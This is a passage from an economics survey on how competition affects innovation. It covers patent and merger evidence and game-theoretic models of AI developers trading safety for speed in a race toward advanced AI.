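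The table applies the paper's formulas to one case in which each step cuts costs by 20%, firms do not discount the future, and a laggard that does no research still catches up by copying at a hazard rate of 20% a year. Competition increases from the top row to the bottom.

| Profit of each level firm, as a share of a leader's | Hazard rate of each level firm | Hazard rate of a laggard | Share of time with one firm ahead | Innovations per century |
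|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.43 | 57% | 49.6 |
| 25% | 0.38 | 0.38 | 67% | 51.1 |
| 0% | 0.46 | 0.35 | 73% | 50.4 |

In half of these innovations, a laggard is catching up, so the frontier advances about once every four years in every row. The innovation rates form an inverted U, but a very shallow one. The same formulas imply that whenever the relationship has this shape, the highest rate of innovation is less than 10% above the lowest.

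In this model, fiercer competition between a fixed number of firms has a larger effect on the gap between them, because one firm is ahead more of the time. It also makes the frontier advance slightly less regularly. During each wait for a new advance, the lagging firm catches up and then one firm breaks away. The total wait is most predictable when these two stages are equally long on average, and fierce competition lengthens the first and shortens the second. The relative spread of the wait rises from 0.71 in the top row to 0.78 in the bottom row.

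### The British evidence

Aghion and colleagues tested the idea on 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by the firms' US patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. They measured competition as 1 minus the industry's average profit margin (profit after the cost of capital, as a share of sales), so 1 means perfect competition and 0.9 means an average margin of 10%. They preferred margins to market shares because many British firms sold abroad, where British market shares are a poor measure of the competition they faced.

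Patenting was highest at an index of about 0.95, close to the median industry. According to the fitted curve, an industry with a 10% margin produced 36% fewer citation-weighted patents than one at the peak, and an industry with a 1% margin produced 31% fewer. The basic model may explain why the curve bends, but the differences it can produce are much smaller than these.

A successful innovator can charge more, which the index would count as weaker competition. To separate cause from effect, Aghion and colleagues used policy changes that affected industries at different times: the Thatcher-era privatisations, the European single market, and interventions by the British Monopolies and Mergers Commission. With this method, the estimated peak moved only from 0.947 to 0.940. This is better evidence of causation than a simple correlation, though privatisation could also change how much a company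 patents for reasons unrelated to competition.

They also tested the prediction about gaps, using the average productivity gap between an industry's firms and its most productive one. When margins fell by five percentage points, that gap grew by about five percentage points. But statisticians seldom know each firm's prices, so a firm that has to charge less can look less productive even if its technology is just as good.

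After two of the paper's authors won the Nobel prize in economics, the statistician Andrew Gelman questioned the inverted U in a blog post, *Questions about statistical claims in paper from recent Nobel prize winners* (2025). He complained that the plotted data look more like a curve that rises and flattens than one that rises and falls. The original analysis fitted a quadratic curve, which cannot rise and then level off.

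*Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"* (Gelman, 2025) reanalysed the data with a more flexible curve and still found an inverted U, with a probability of over 99% that patenting first rises and then falls as competition increases. But this result depends on assuming that the curve has the same shape in all 17 industries. The reanalysis also kept the original measures and compared profit margins with patents in the same year, although research takes time to affect either.

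Using the same data, Boldrin, Correa and colleagues (2011) report in *Competition and Innovation* that the inverted U disappears under careful examination and that patent citations rise with competition. According to Griffith and Van Reenen, a later paper by Correa found that citations rose with competition only until 1982, when the United States set up a new appeals court for patent cases, and that there was no relationship afterwards. The new court could matter because the British study counts US patents. Together, these analyses support the rise at low levels of competition better than the fall at high levels.

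### Conflicting results in other data

Three studies of American data reached different conclusions about how competition affects innovation. *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited* (Hashmi, 2013) studied listed manufacturers and isolated the effect of competition using exchange-rate movements, which change how much foreign competition firms face. It found that citation-weighted patents fell slightly as competition increased. *Competition & Innovation* (Correa and Ornaghi, 2014) also studied manufacturing, but found that technological progress, measured by either patents or productivity, was faster in more competitive markets. *Are Markups Too High?* (Cavenaile, Celik and Tian, 2023) found an inverted U for several measures of innovation.

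Hashmi suggests that the British and American results may differ because firms in British industries are closer together technologically. When the model allows gaps of more than one step between firms, it can produce a rising curve, a falling one or an inverted U, depending on how close the firms are. That makes the theory easier to reconcile with any particular result but harder to test. Hashmi acknowledges that differences between the data sets could equally be responsible.

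Griffith and Van Reenen also cite studies that support an inverted U in France, Switzerland, the Netherlands and South Africa, one that found a positive relationship in Spain, and others from Sweden and Japan that cast doubt on the pattern. They conclude that the inverted U has held up reasonably well, and that the relationship is more often positive than negative. Griffith co-wrote the original British study, so this conclusion is not neutral, but the review also reports the contrary results.

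Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure innovation. Research spending measures what firms put into innovation, but British companies mostly did not have to report it before 1990. Aghion and colleagues found an inverted U in the research spending they could observe, but it was not statistically significant. Productivity reflects the results of innovation, but most firms raise theirs by adopting technology that already exists elsewhere.

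Patents are closer to invention, but their value ranges from almost nothing to billions. Boldrin and colleagues add that many innovations are never patented, and that firms obtain many patents for legal reasons that have little to do with innovation. Weighting patents by citations accounts for differences in value but not for differences in how readily firms patent. If tougher competition leads a firm to patent inventions it would otherwise have kept secret, its patent count will rise without any increase in innovation.

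Even a correct estimate of the curve would not be enough to predict the effect of a particular change in market structure. Cavenaile and colleagues fitted a model to the American economy in which a few large firms in each industry compete with one another and with many small ones. Competition from small firms was weaker in 1995–2004 than in 1976–1994, and profit margins were higher. Restoring the earlier level of competition in the model would lower prices, but it would also make research less profitable and reduce economic growth by about a fifth. This result applies to competition from small firms that mostly follow the leaders, not to the addition of another leader.

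### Counting rivals

The model behind the inverted U always has two firms, and competition increases when they collude less. Gilbert, Riis and Riis (2017), in *Stepwise Innovation by an Oligopoly*, extended the model to any number of firms and found that adding rivals can have the opposite effect on innovation from making two rivals compete harder.

In one of the two kinds of market studied, firms sell identical products, and only those at the technological frontier make a profit. If lagging firms get no help from copying, making two firms compete much harder lowers the rate of innovation by about 10%. Adding firms raises the rate, and losing one can do significant harm even in an industry of five or six.

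In markets where firms sell differing products, making two firms' products much closer substitutes raises innovation about fourfold, but adding firms has a much smaller effect. Innovation peaks at three firms when the products are moderately close substitutes and at five when they are very close. Going from three firms to two cuts innovation by 16% in the first case and 20% in the second.

In these simulations, as in the earlier example of Loury's model, the cost of research rises with the square of a firm's hazard rate. Each new firm therefore adds a cheap source of research as well as a competitor, so the simulations don't isolate rivalry as the cause.

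Marshall and Parra (2019), in *Innovation and Competition*, also distinguish competition in research from competition in the product market. They show that fewer competitors can increase research and even benefit consumers in the long run, depending on how profits in the product market change.

The distinction matters for merger policy because a merger changes the number of firms, while most of the statistical evidence concerns profit margins. According to Gilbert's earlier review, US regulators challenged 109 mergers between 2000 and 2003 and gave harm to innovation as a reason in 41 of them.

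### Microprocessors and hard disks

Studies of single industries can measure technical progress directly. *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) examined personal computer processors between 1993 and 2004, when Intel and its smaller rival AMD made 95% of them. It measured innovation by the processors' speed on standard tests, which doubled about every seven quarters.

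"Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?" (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) uses a model to estimate what would happen in the processor market without AMD, since nobody has observed that. The model covers how the two firms set prices and invest and how customers decide when to upgrade, with parameters chosen to match the industry's actual prices, market shares and rates of innovation. Removing AMD from the model made innovation 4.2% faster but raised prices by 50%, leaving consumers $12 billion a year worse off despite the better processors.

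Innovation would be faster without AMD because processors last for years. In 2004, 82% of computer purchases replaced an older machine, so even a monopolist has to compete with the processors it has already sold. Without AMD, Intel would earn more on each upgrade and would have more reason to make customers want to upgrade. If first-time buyers had arrived much faster, upgrades would have mattered less and a monopoly would have innovated more slowly. The result is therefore specific to a durable product in a fairly mature market.

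The effect of competition on innovation also depends on how much firms learn from their rivals. In Goettler and Gordon's simulations, two firms innovate faster than a monopolist when the laggard learns a moderate amount from the leader. The monopolist innovates faster if the laggard would learn nothing, because the laggard then falls too far behind and gives up. It also innovates faster if the laggard would learn a great deal, because the leader then has little reason to stay ahead.

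The hard disk industry offers a wider range of market structures. About a dozen companies made hard disks in the mid-1990s, and three remained 20 years later. The Herfindahl index of concentration, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.08 in 1985 to 0.25 in 2011 and 0.38 in 2013. Igami and Uetake (2020), in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, fitted a model to this history and found that a firm's incentive to innovate rises with the number of rivals and then levels off.

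They also simulated what would have happened under different merger rules. The figures below come from their 2019 presentation of the study.

| Regulator blocks mergers when this many firms remain | Average number of firms | Mergers | Closures | Innovations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (so allows every merger) | 5.8 | 6.1 | 6.2 | 45.5 |
| 2 or fewer | 6.1 | 4.9 | 7.1 | 47.8 |
| 3 or fewer (closest to actual policy) | 6.2 | 4.2 | 7.7 | 48.8 |
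| 6 or fewer | 6.5 | 2.7 | 9.0 | 50.5 |

Allowing every merger would have reduced the number of innovations by 7% compared with actual policy, and the strictest merger rule would have increased it by 3%. The effects are small partly because a struggling company that cannot sell itself to a rival often closes instead, so the rules do little to change the number of firms. The average position of the technological frontier changes even less, by about 1% between the loosest and strictest rules, because many of the innovations come from firms catching up.

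Part of the model's result also follows from its assumptions. Each firm gets occasional turns, in which it can innovate, buy a rival, leave the market or do nothing. A merger removes one of these firms, and with it a possible research effort. If the buyer kept the other firm's laboratory open and independent, the loss could be smaller.

*Mergers and Innovation* (Bennato, Davies and colleagues, 2018) examines research spending, patents, the number of new models and their prices after the industry went from five firms to three in 2012. The study's 2021 version reports important differences between the surviving firms. An average effect of "fewer competitors" can therefore hide quite different responses by individual firms.

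### Changes in competition policy

Government action against monopolies and cartels can change competition more abruptly than ordinary market forces do. According to Griffith and Van Reenen, Watzinger and co-authors (2020) found that innovation increased substantially after the US government broke up the telephone monopoly AT&T. Kang (2020), by contrast, examined all the cartels that US authorities prosecuted and found more innovation while the cartels were operating than after the authorities suppressed them. Kang attributes this to the cartels' profits, which helped members pay for research. This supports Schumpeter's point about funding, but it does not show that firms need monopoly power if they can borrow.

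Evidence from competition laws covers many more firms but is less decisive about causes. *Competition Laws and Corporate Innovation* uses 1.4 million yearly observations of firms in 68 countries between 1991 and 2015. Stricter laws were associated with more patents per firm, and with patents that were more exploratory and cited more by later inventors. This suggests that competition may affect the kind of research firms choose as well as the amount, but governments that tighten competition law may also be making other reforms that encourage invention.

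### What happens after a patent race

Comparisons between industries cannot show whether firms are racing for the same invention. Thompson and Kuhn found that about one in ten US patents was in a race. They could observe these races because the patent office normally keeps an application secret for 18 months, so a second firm may apply for the same invention without knowing that it has already lost.

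Races were especially common in information technology. Many continued well into development, so a tiny lead does not always make rivals quit at once.

Thompson and Kuhn estimated the effect of winning a patent race by comparing firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost. Winners did 14% more related research afterwards than losers, and their later work stayed closer to the patented invention. Losers more often tried to invent around the patent. A close race can therefore increase the number of approaches in a field, because two firms that were pursuing the same idea go on to pursue different ones.

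Winning a race had no detectable effect on a firm's total research spending or profits. Large firms take part in many races and the largest win about as many as they lose, so a single result makes little difference to them. A single race will therefore seldom turn an industry of large, diversified firms into a monopoly, even if the winner takes the whole prize.

### Average rates and unevenness

Most of these studies estimate an average, such as patents per year or the rate at which processors get faster, rather than how evenly innovations arrive. A change in the average still indirectly affects unevenness, because progress is smoother when there are more innovations a year.

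The random-steps formula makes it possible to translate the estimates above, on the assumption that any extra innovation comes as more steps of the same kind:

| Change | Effect on average innovation | Implied effect on relative spread |
|---|---|---|
| Removing AMD from the processor market | 4% higher | 2% lower |
| Strictest hard disk merger rule instead of none | 11% higher | 5% lower |
| Two firms instead of three in the model of Gilbert and colleagues | 16 to 20% lower | 9 to 12% higher |

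These figures are rough, especially the last, because advances in that model do not arrive independently. But they suggest that competition's effect on the average rate of innovation would change unevenness only slightly. To have a large effect on unevenness, the number of firms would have to alter the size of the advances or how independent they are, and estimates of the average rate contain almost no information about either.

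The processor data measure unevenness directly. Frontier performance improved by an average of 10.2% a quarter at Intel and 11% at AMD, but more than a fifth of quarters brought no improvement and nearly a fifth brought gains of over 20%. The standard deviation of the quarterly gains was slightly larger than their average. If the quarters were independent, the standard deviation of yearly progress would be a little over half its average, about the same as in a field that averages four equal steps a year. The largest gains came from complete redesigns, such as Intel's move to the Pentium. Two firms dominated the market throughout, however, so the data cannot show whether five would have produced smoother progress.

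A better test would compare the spread of yearly gains across industries with similar research budgets but different numbers of firms. It would also need to count research efforts separately from sellers. A price war between two companies can lower profit margins without changing the number of laboratories. Margins also don't reflect competition between research rivals that have nothing to sell yet, as Genzyme and Novazyme were. The drug-project study and the software contests described earlier come closer to this test because they count the attempts themselves.

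## Models of the race between AI developers

AI is one of the few fields in which outsiders can estimate each competitor's research effort without relying on patents, sales or profits. Developers train and run their models on specialised chips, and the capacity of those chips is called *compute*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for five American developers in December 2025, in units of one Nvidia H100 chip:

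| Developer | Compute (million H100s) | 90% range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19% |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10% |

The Herfindahl index of these shares is 0.22, about the same as for four or five equal firms. The ranking may soon change, since OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025. The figures include compute used to serve customers. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025, but the others may split theirs differently.

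Five developers can make far more than five attempts, because one developer with a million H100s could run dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. But the developers are not fully independent. Anthropic rents compute from Google, a direct rival, and SpaceX leases some of its own compute to both. Trouble at one supplier could therefore delay several competitors.

Counts of the developers at the frontier vary. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) lists five, a choice it attributes partly to its staff's greater familiarity with the American industry. The newsletter Interconnects counts four substantive providers of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service. Many more developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Several of the best-known open-weight developers are Chinese, although Chinese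 companies owned only about 5% of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that closed models held the top four places on one index of model capability in September 2026 and open-weight models held the next four.

Open-weight developers are months behind the best closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that on 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on an index that combines many tests. The lag is longer for some skills, such as cybersecurity, where Barry puts it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?*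 analyzed 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. This may be because some developers tune their models to the public tests.

Even open-weight developers keep much of their method secret. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open weights from open source, which also includes the training data and code. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its data. A rival can use such a model immediately but must work out for itself how to make one.

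### Trading safety for speed

Formal models of this race go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In the model, each of n teams has a random ability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety finishes first, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works instead of causing a disaster.

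If the teams know one another's abilities, the most capable team wins, but it can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows. Its average lead over the runner-up is μ/(n + 1), where n is the number of teams and μ is the range of possible abilities. This lead is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five, so the winner takes fewer precautions on average when it has more rivals.

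The effect can reverse if each team knows only its own ability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. Suppose a rival's success is worth half as much to a team as its own. By the paper's formulas, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 56% to 72% if μ is 1, but lowers it from 4.7% to 4.0% if μ is 4. The model shows which teams hurry, but it has no dates, so it can't be used to estimate how much time they save.

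Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They find that when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, a larger share of it goes to speed.

A simpler race, in which n firms share 100 units of resources equally, shows how this can happen. A firm's chance of finishing first is its share of all spending on speed, and its chance of then avoiding disaster is the fraction of its own resources that it spends on safety. A firm gains only if it wins and avoids disaster. In equilibrium, each firm spends a fraction (n − 1)/(2n − 1) of its resources on speed, so the total spent on speed is about 33 units with two firms, 40 with three, 44 with five and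 47 with ten.

Firms with more rivals spend more on speed because they gain proportionally more from it. If a firm with one equal rival doubles its speed, its chance of winning rises from a half to two-thirds, an increase of 33%. If a firm with nine equal rivals does the same, its chance rises from 10% to 18%, an increase of 82%.

This comparison holds resources fixed, as the conjecture requires, and the number of firms affects the date of the discovery. If each firm's hazard rate (its chance of making the discovery per unit of time) is proportional to its spending on speed, ten firms take 30% less time than two, on average. But the relative spread of the discovery time (its standard deviation divided by its mean) stays at 1, as in any race where the chance of discovery doesn't depend on how much time has passed.

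Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical number of firms, above which firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an ordinary patent race, a firm that expects to lose money can drop out. Dropping out of this race would not protect a firm from a catastrophe caused by a rival, as Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. The firm may as well stay and hope to win. Poor prospects may therefore drive out fewer firms than they do in other industries.

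### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assigns dates to the race using a model of "takeoff", the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each developer's compute doubles every six months, or quadruples every year, which is the growth rate Epoch AI found at OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports the same rate for Anthropic's spending on compute.

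Every developer puts a constant share x of its compute into making models more capable and 5% into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of progress. With Gan's numbers, the length of the takeoff in months, T, follows from:

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/x)

A research share of 50% gives 18 months. Halving it to 25% gives 22 months, because compute keeps growing during the delay.

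In the model, developers want to arrive early because a head start improves their odds of winning a commercial prize. Each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a year multiplies them by 2.5. But faster research leaves less time for safety research to accumulate, which makes a catastrophe more likely. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the business of all of them. Gan calls the rate of catastrophe the hazard, whereas the hazard rate in the earlier models is the rate of success.

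With three developers, a month's delay costs a developer 2.5% of its expected payoff through worse odds of the prize and 0.25% through discounting. The benefit is a lower risk of catastrophe, but the developer's own research accounts for only a third of the industry's risk. It therefore accepts the delay only if the same delay by everyone would lower accumulated risk by three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. (Accumulated risk is the rate of catastrophe added up over time.) With N developers, the general condition for accepting a month's delay is:

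reduction in accumulated risk ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize as a share of the industry's total value. Under a common rule, all the developers adopt the single research share that maximises their joint payoff. No developer falls behind a rival by waiting, and the joint payoff reflects the whole risk, so a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers accumulated risk by just 0.25%.

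| Arrangement | Share of compute for research | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months |
| Race, but each counts its own risk in full | 3.1% | 37 months |
| Race, but arriving early does not help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months |

The contest for the prize accounts for most of the 51-month difference between racing and the common rule. Removing the contest first adds 37 months (calculated by putting the 3.1% share into the formula above), and removing it after the developers count their own risk in full adds 32 months.

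The 18 months is an assumption, however, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which three companies race. Gan chose κ so that three racing developers would put 50% of their compute into research, which makes their takeoff last 18 months. The model can therefore show how the length of takeoff changes with the rules or the number of developers, but not why a race should take 18 months.

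The 69-month figure depends on the same scenario, in which a full-speed takeoff has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the chance is 25%, Gan's common rule allows a research share of 0.72%, and the takeoff lasts about 48 months. Capability research nearly stops at either share, 0.06% or 0.72%. A developer at 0.06% finishes only because its compute grows nearly 2,900-fold over the 69 months.

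### When more developers race harder

The effect of adding developers in Gan's model depends on an assumption about risk. In one version, the industry has a fixed total risk at any given research share, and the developers divide it equally. In the other, each developer adds the same amount of risk. The table gives the reduction in accumulated risk that would persuade a developer to accept a month's delay. A higher figure means a faster race.

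| Developers | Required reduction, fixed total risk | Resulting takeoff | Required reduction, fixed risk per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 27.7 months | 7.5% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 18.0 months | 8.3% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 14.6 months | 8.0% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 14.6 months | 7.5% |

When the total risk is fixed, each new developer reduces the share of it that comes from any one developer's research, so each worries less about its own speed. Each also has one more rival to win the prize from. With four or five developers, all of them put 95% of their compute, the maximum, into research.

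When the risk per developer is fixed, adding developers changes only how hard they race. They race harder with three developers than with two. Beyond three, each developer's chance of winning becomes so small that the prize makes up less of its expected earnings, which weakens the incentive to hurry, and five developers race no harder than two.

It is hard to say which assumption is better. If the main danger is that each company's own models escape control, another company probably adds risk. But if all the companies' models share the same flaw, the total risk may depend little on the number of companies.

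The table also doesn't predict how quickly five real developers would finish. Each added developer brings its own compute, so the industry's total resources grow with the number of firms, unlike in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. The 18 months could equally describe a race between five developers. In a separate check, Gan refits the contest so that five developers choose the 50% share, and the result is again 18 months.

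In this model, each research share leads to one exact arrival date, and identical developers all arrive together. Extra developers change the date only by changing how hard everyone works. They don't bring it forward by giving the field more chances of an early success, as they do in a memoryless race. The date's relative spread and the gap between the leader and the runner-up are both zero with any number of developers, so the model can't be used to study variance. Yet the date is highly uncertain in practice. Gan notes that the AI Futures Project's published forecasts for the same stretch have medians of 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years.

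One developer's restraint does little to slow the frontier. If one of the three cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and by Gan's formula they finish in about 20 months. When one developer makes a small cut, its rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each developer would be worth without it, where N is the number of developers. That multiple is zero with two developers, three with three and fifteen with five, so rivals are more likely to speed up in a larger field. The economists quoted by UChicago Harris are more hopeful, and expect competitors to slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution.

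Gan also expects no change in speed from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord is voluntary and covers safety controls and audits, but not how fast companies develop AI.

### Publishing everything

Full and immediate publication removes the race in Gan's model, because all developers work from the same frontier and nobody can get ahead. A developer that advances the frontier also raises the risk in everyone's AI models, so it has to weigh all the added risk against the benefit of an earlier date. Without any rule, the developers choose the same 69-month pace that a common rule would set.

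Sharing had the opposite effect in the earlier example, where ten research teams that published their results got ten times as far as one team. Gan measures the developers' joint effort by their average research share, so three developers that share everything progress no faster than one. If the three combined their compute and kept their research shares at 50%, the takeoff would shorten from 18 months to about 12.5 under the same formula. Publication slows progress in the model only because the developers fear a catastrophe enough to cut their research once they can no longer gain a lead.

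Gan points out that in practice developers release their work late and keep some research private, and that their releases also reach foreign competitors. Any delay restores some of the competition between developers. A four-month head start, the average lag of open-weight models, would give a developer odds of 1.35 to 1 of beating a single rival.

### Stopping, slowing and hidden leads

Developers in Gan's model choose one research share and keep to it, so they cannot respond to their rivals. Two other models from 2026 allow responses but include only two firms. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), both firms advance at the same fixed speed until they decide to stop for good, so competition affects how far they go but not how fast. Further development raises the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

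If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the firms push the frontier at least as far as a monopolist would. They push it no further than the point at which a firm would want to stop if an equally advanced rival had just stopped. In one example, the firms divide a fixed market, each year of lead multiplies a firm's sales relative to its rival's by 2.7, and each year of development raises the yearly disaster rate by 10 percentage points. The firms then stop after 1.6 to 5 years.

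Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument for the upper limit also holds with more firms. In the example, the limit rises to 6.7 years with three firms and 9 years with ten, because a firm with a small share of the market has proportionally more to gain from a lead. If firms notice only after a delay that a rival has stopped, they may go past the limit, and if the delay is long enough, they may never stop.

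*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can also slow down, pause and resume. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of safety research, advances at a steady pace. Disaster is possible only while the leading firm is beyond it.

Suppose safety advances at half of a firm's top speed. Working at top speed raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 40% a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 20% a year, and the firms discount the future at 30% a year. If going past the threshold brings a constant disaster rate of less than 10% a year, the firms cannot sustain a slower pace, and racing is an equilibrium. If the rate is above 20%, they can keep pace with safety, and always racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between 10% and 20%, the same two firms might advance at full speed or at half speed, depending on what each expects the other to do. Players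 in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment likewise tended to match their rival's last move.

The firms also stay close together in the slower equilibrium, because a leader that is not too far beyond the safety threshold waits for its rival to catch up. In the classic patent races, by contrast, a small lead could drive the rival out.

This cooperation is harder to sustain if rivals cannot see how capable a firm's unreleased models are. If firms release models six months after developing them internally, a firm in the example could race unseen and gain a lead worth three months of top-speed work. Its rival could then start racing too, but could not catch up.

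The firms can tolerate a longer lag when a disaster is more likely. In the example, they can still cooperate with a lag of up to about 6 months if the disaster rate is 11% a year, 13 months if it is 12%, and just over three years if it is 15%. At 20% or more, they can cooperate however long the lag is.

Public comparisons of models measure the time between releases, so they cannot reveal a hidden lead. If a closed developer releases a model four months before an open-weight developer releases a comparable one, but held its model back for six months longer, its research is ten months ahead. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could report on unreleased models, which would give rivals less reason to fear a secret lead.

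## Whether these models predict smooth or uneven progress in AI

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has made the best-known argument that competition will keep AI progress smooth. It assumes that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to make than the full version and almost as valuable, and that many people are trying to make one. If so, somebody should make the worse version first, and the full version will then be only a small improvement on it.

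The same reasoning applies to investment. In the essay that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discuss, Christiano argues that if someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worth raising half as much six months earlier to train one that could only transform it. He therefore expects world output to double over some four-year period, growing about 19% a year on average, before it first doubles in a single year. He has put the chance that he is wrong about this at around 30%.

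Adding firms does not necessarily make the weaker version more likely to arrive before the full one. Suppose each firm has a hazard rate of 4% a year for the weaker version and 1% for the full one. The weaker version comes first 80% of the time, whether there is one firm or a hundred, because extra firms speed up both searches equally. The number of teams matters more if people might overlook the weaker version. If each team has a 30% chance of trying it, the chance that at least one does is 30% with one team and 97% with ten, whether the ten work at separate firms or independently within one company.

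Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, disputes the second premise. He accepts that every technology has precursors, but denies that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the impact. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used nearly all the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. Chimpanzee brains share most of the human brain's design, but chimpanzees have had almost none of the effect on the world that humans have. Christiano replies that AI developers will select for usefulness, whereas evolution did not. Yudkowsky answers that the human case still proves that a small change in design can produce a large change in ability.

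*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, measures the size of a technological advance by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it was worth. AI Impacts had verified only about five advances worth more than ten years, and it found no convincing reason to expect AI to be an exception. But it excluded measures that start from zero, such as the number of Bitcoin transactions. It argues that an important new technology would also cause a jump in some broader measure with a longer history, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

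### Where the field begins and ends

Another objection is that the prediction depends on how one defines the field. When the Wright brothers flew, few people were working on heavier-than-air machines, but many were working on flight if balloons and airships count. Someone could explain any jump after the fact by defining the successful approach as its own uncrowded field.

Under the random-steps formula, the spread of yearly progress depends heavily on how broadly the field is defined. Suppose a field has 20 equally valuable subfields, each averaging five equal steps a year. Yearly progress has a relative spread of 45% in each subfield and 10% in the whole field. If one subfield comes to account for half the value of the field's progress, the spread for the whole field rises to 23%, even if nobody joins or leaves. Whether AI counts as a crowded field therefore depends on how much of its future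 progress will come from approaches that many people are already pursuing.

Christiano expects a new approach to start out worse than the old one and to attract money before it overtakes the old one. Observers would then see the new approach gradually catching up. On this view, a new idea may abruptly change the speed of progress without causing a sudden jump in the best performance available.

Incremental progress may also be a cause of competition, as well as a result of it. A field that offers many small improvements attracts many researchers, because each can expect to find one. If so, the large number of AI researchers is evidence that recent progress has been incremental, but weak evidence about the next large idea.

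### A few developers, close together

The Herfindahl index given earlier for five American developers was 0.22. If their results were independent, averaging across them would cut the relative spread of progress to 47% of a single firm's.

Google's return to the frontier in September 2026 shows some of this smoothing. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's new model scored 53 on an index of model capability, 12 points above the company's previous best, the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash. The frontier did not move, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had already scored 53. If Google had been the only developer and had released the same models, the frontier would have jumped 12 points.

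The leading models also score close together on other measures. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon ties with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, just behind another Anthropic model and GPT-6 Astra. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the ten best models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of one another on a similar scale, which equals about four months of progress at the frontier's average rate.

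Developers may be close because they adopt the same ideas. In Ho and colleagues' data, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and these models came from more than one developer. Sharing ideas lets developers build on one another's steps, but it also makes their good and bad years coincide. Averaging the results of five equal firms reduces the relative spread to 45% of a single firm's if the results are independent, but only to 77% if they have a correlation of 0.5. Sharing in AI is partial, since rivals can download open-weight models within months but seldom get the full recipe.

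### Large and small algorithmic gains

Smoothness also depends on the size of each step. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much individual changes in method had improved the training of language models. Their unit is the compute-equivalent gain, which is tenfold if the old method needs ten times as much compute as the new one to reach the same performance.

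The researchers began with a small Transformer, the design behind modern language models. They replaced one component at a time with an older alternative and measured how much more compute the model then needed to predict text equally well. Most replacements increased the compute needed by a factor of less than 1.5, and a few increased it by a factor of about 2. Together, the newer components made the model 7.9 times as efficient as one using the LSTM, the leading earlier design. This is less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate gains, because some of the components have overlapping benefits.

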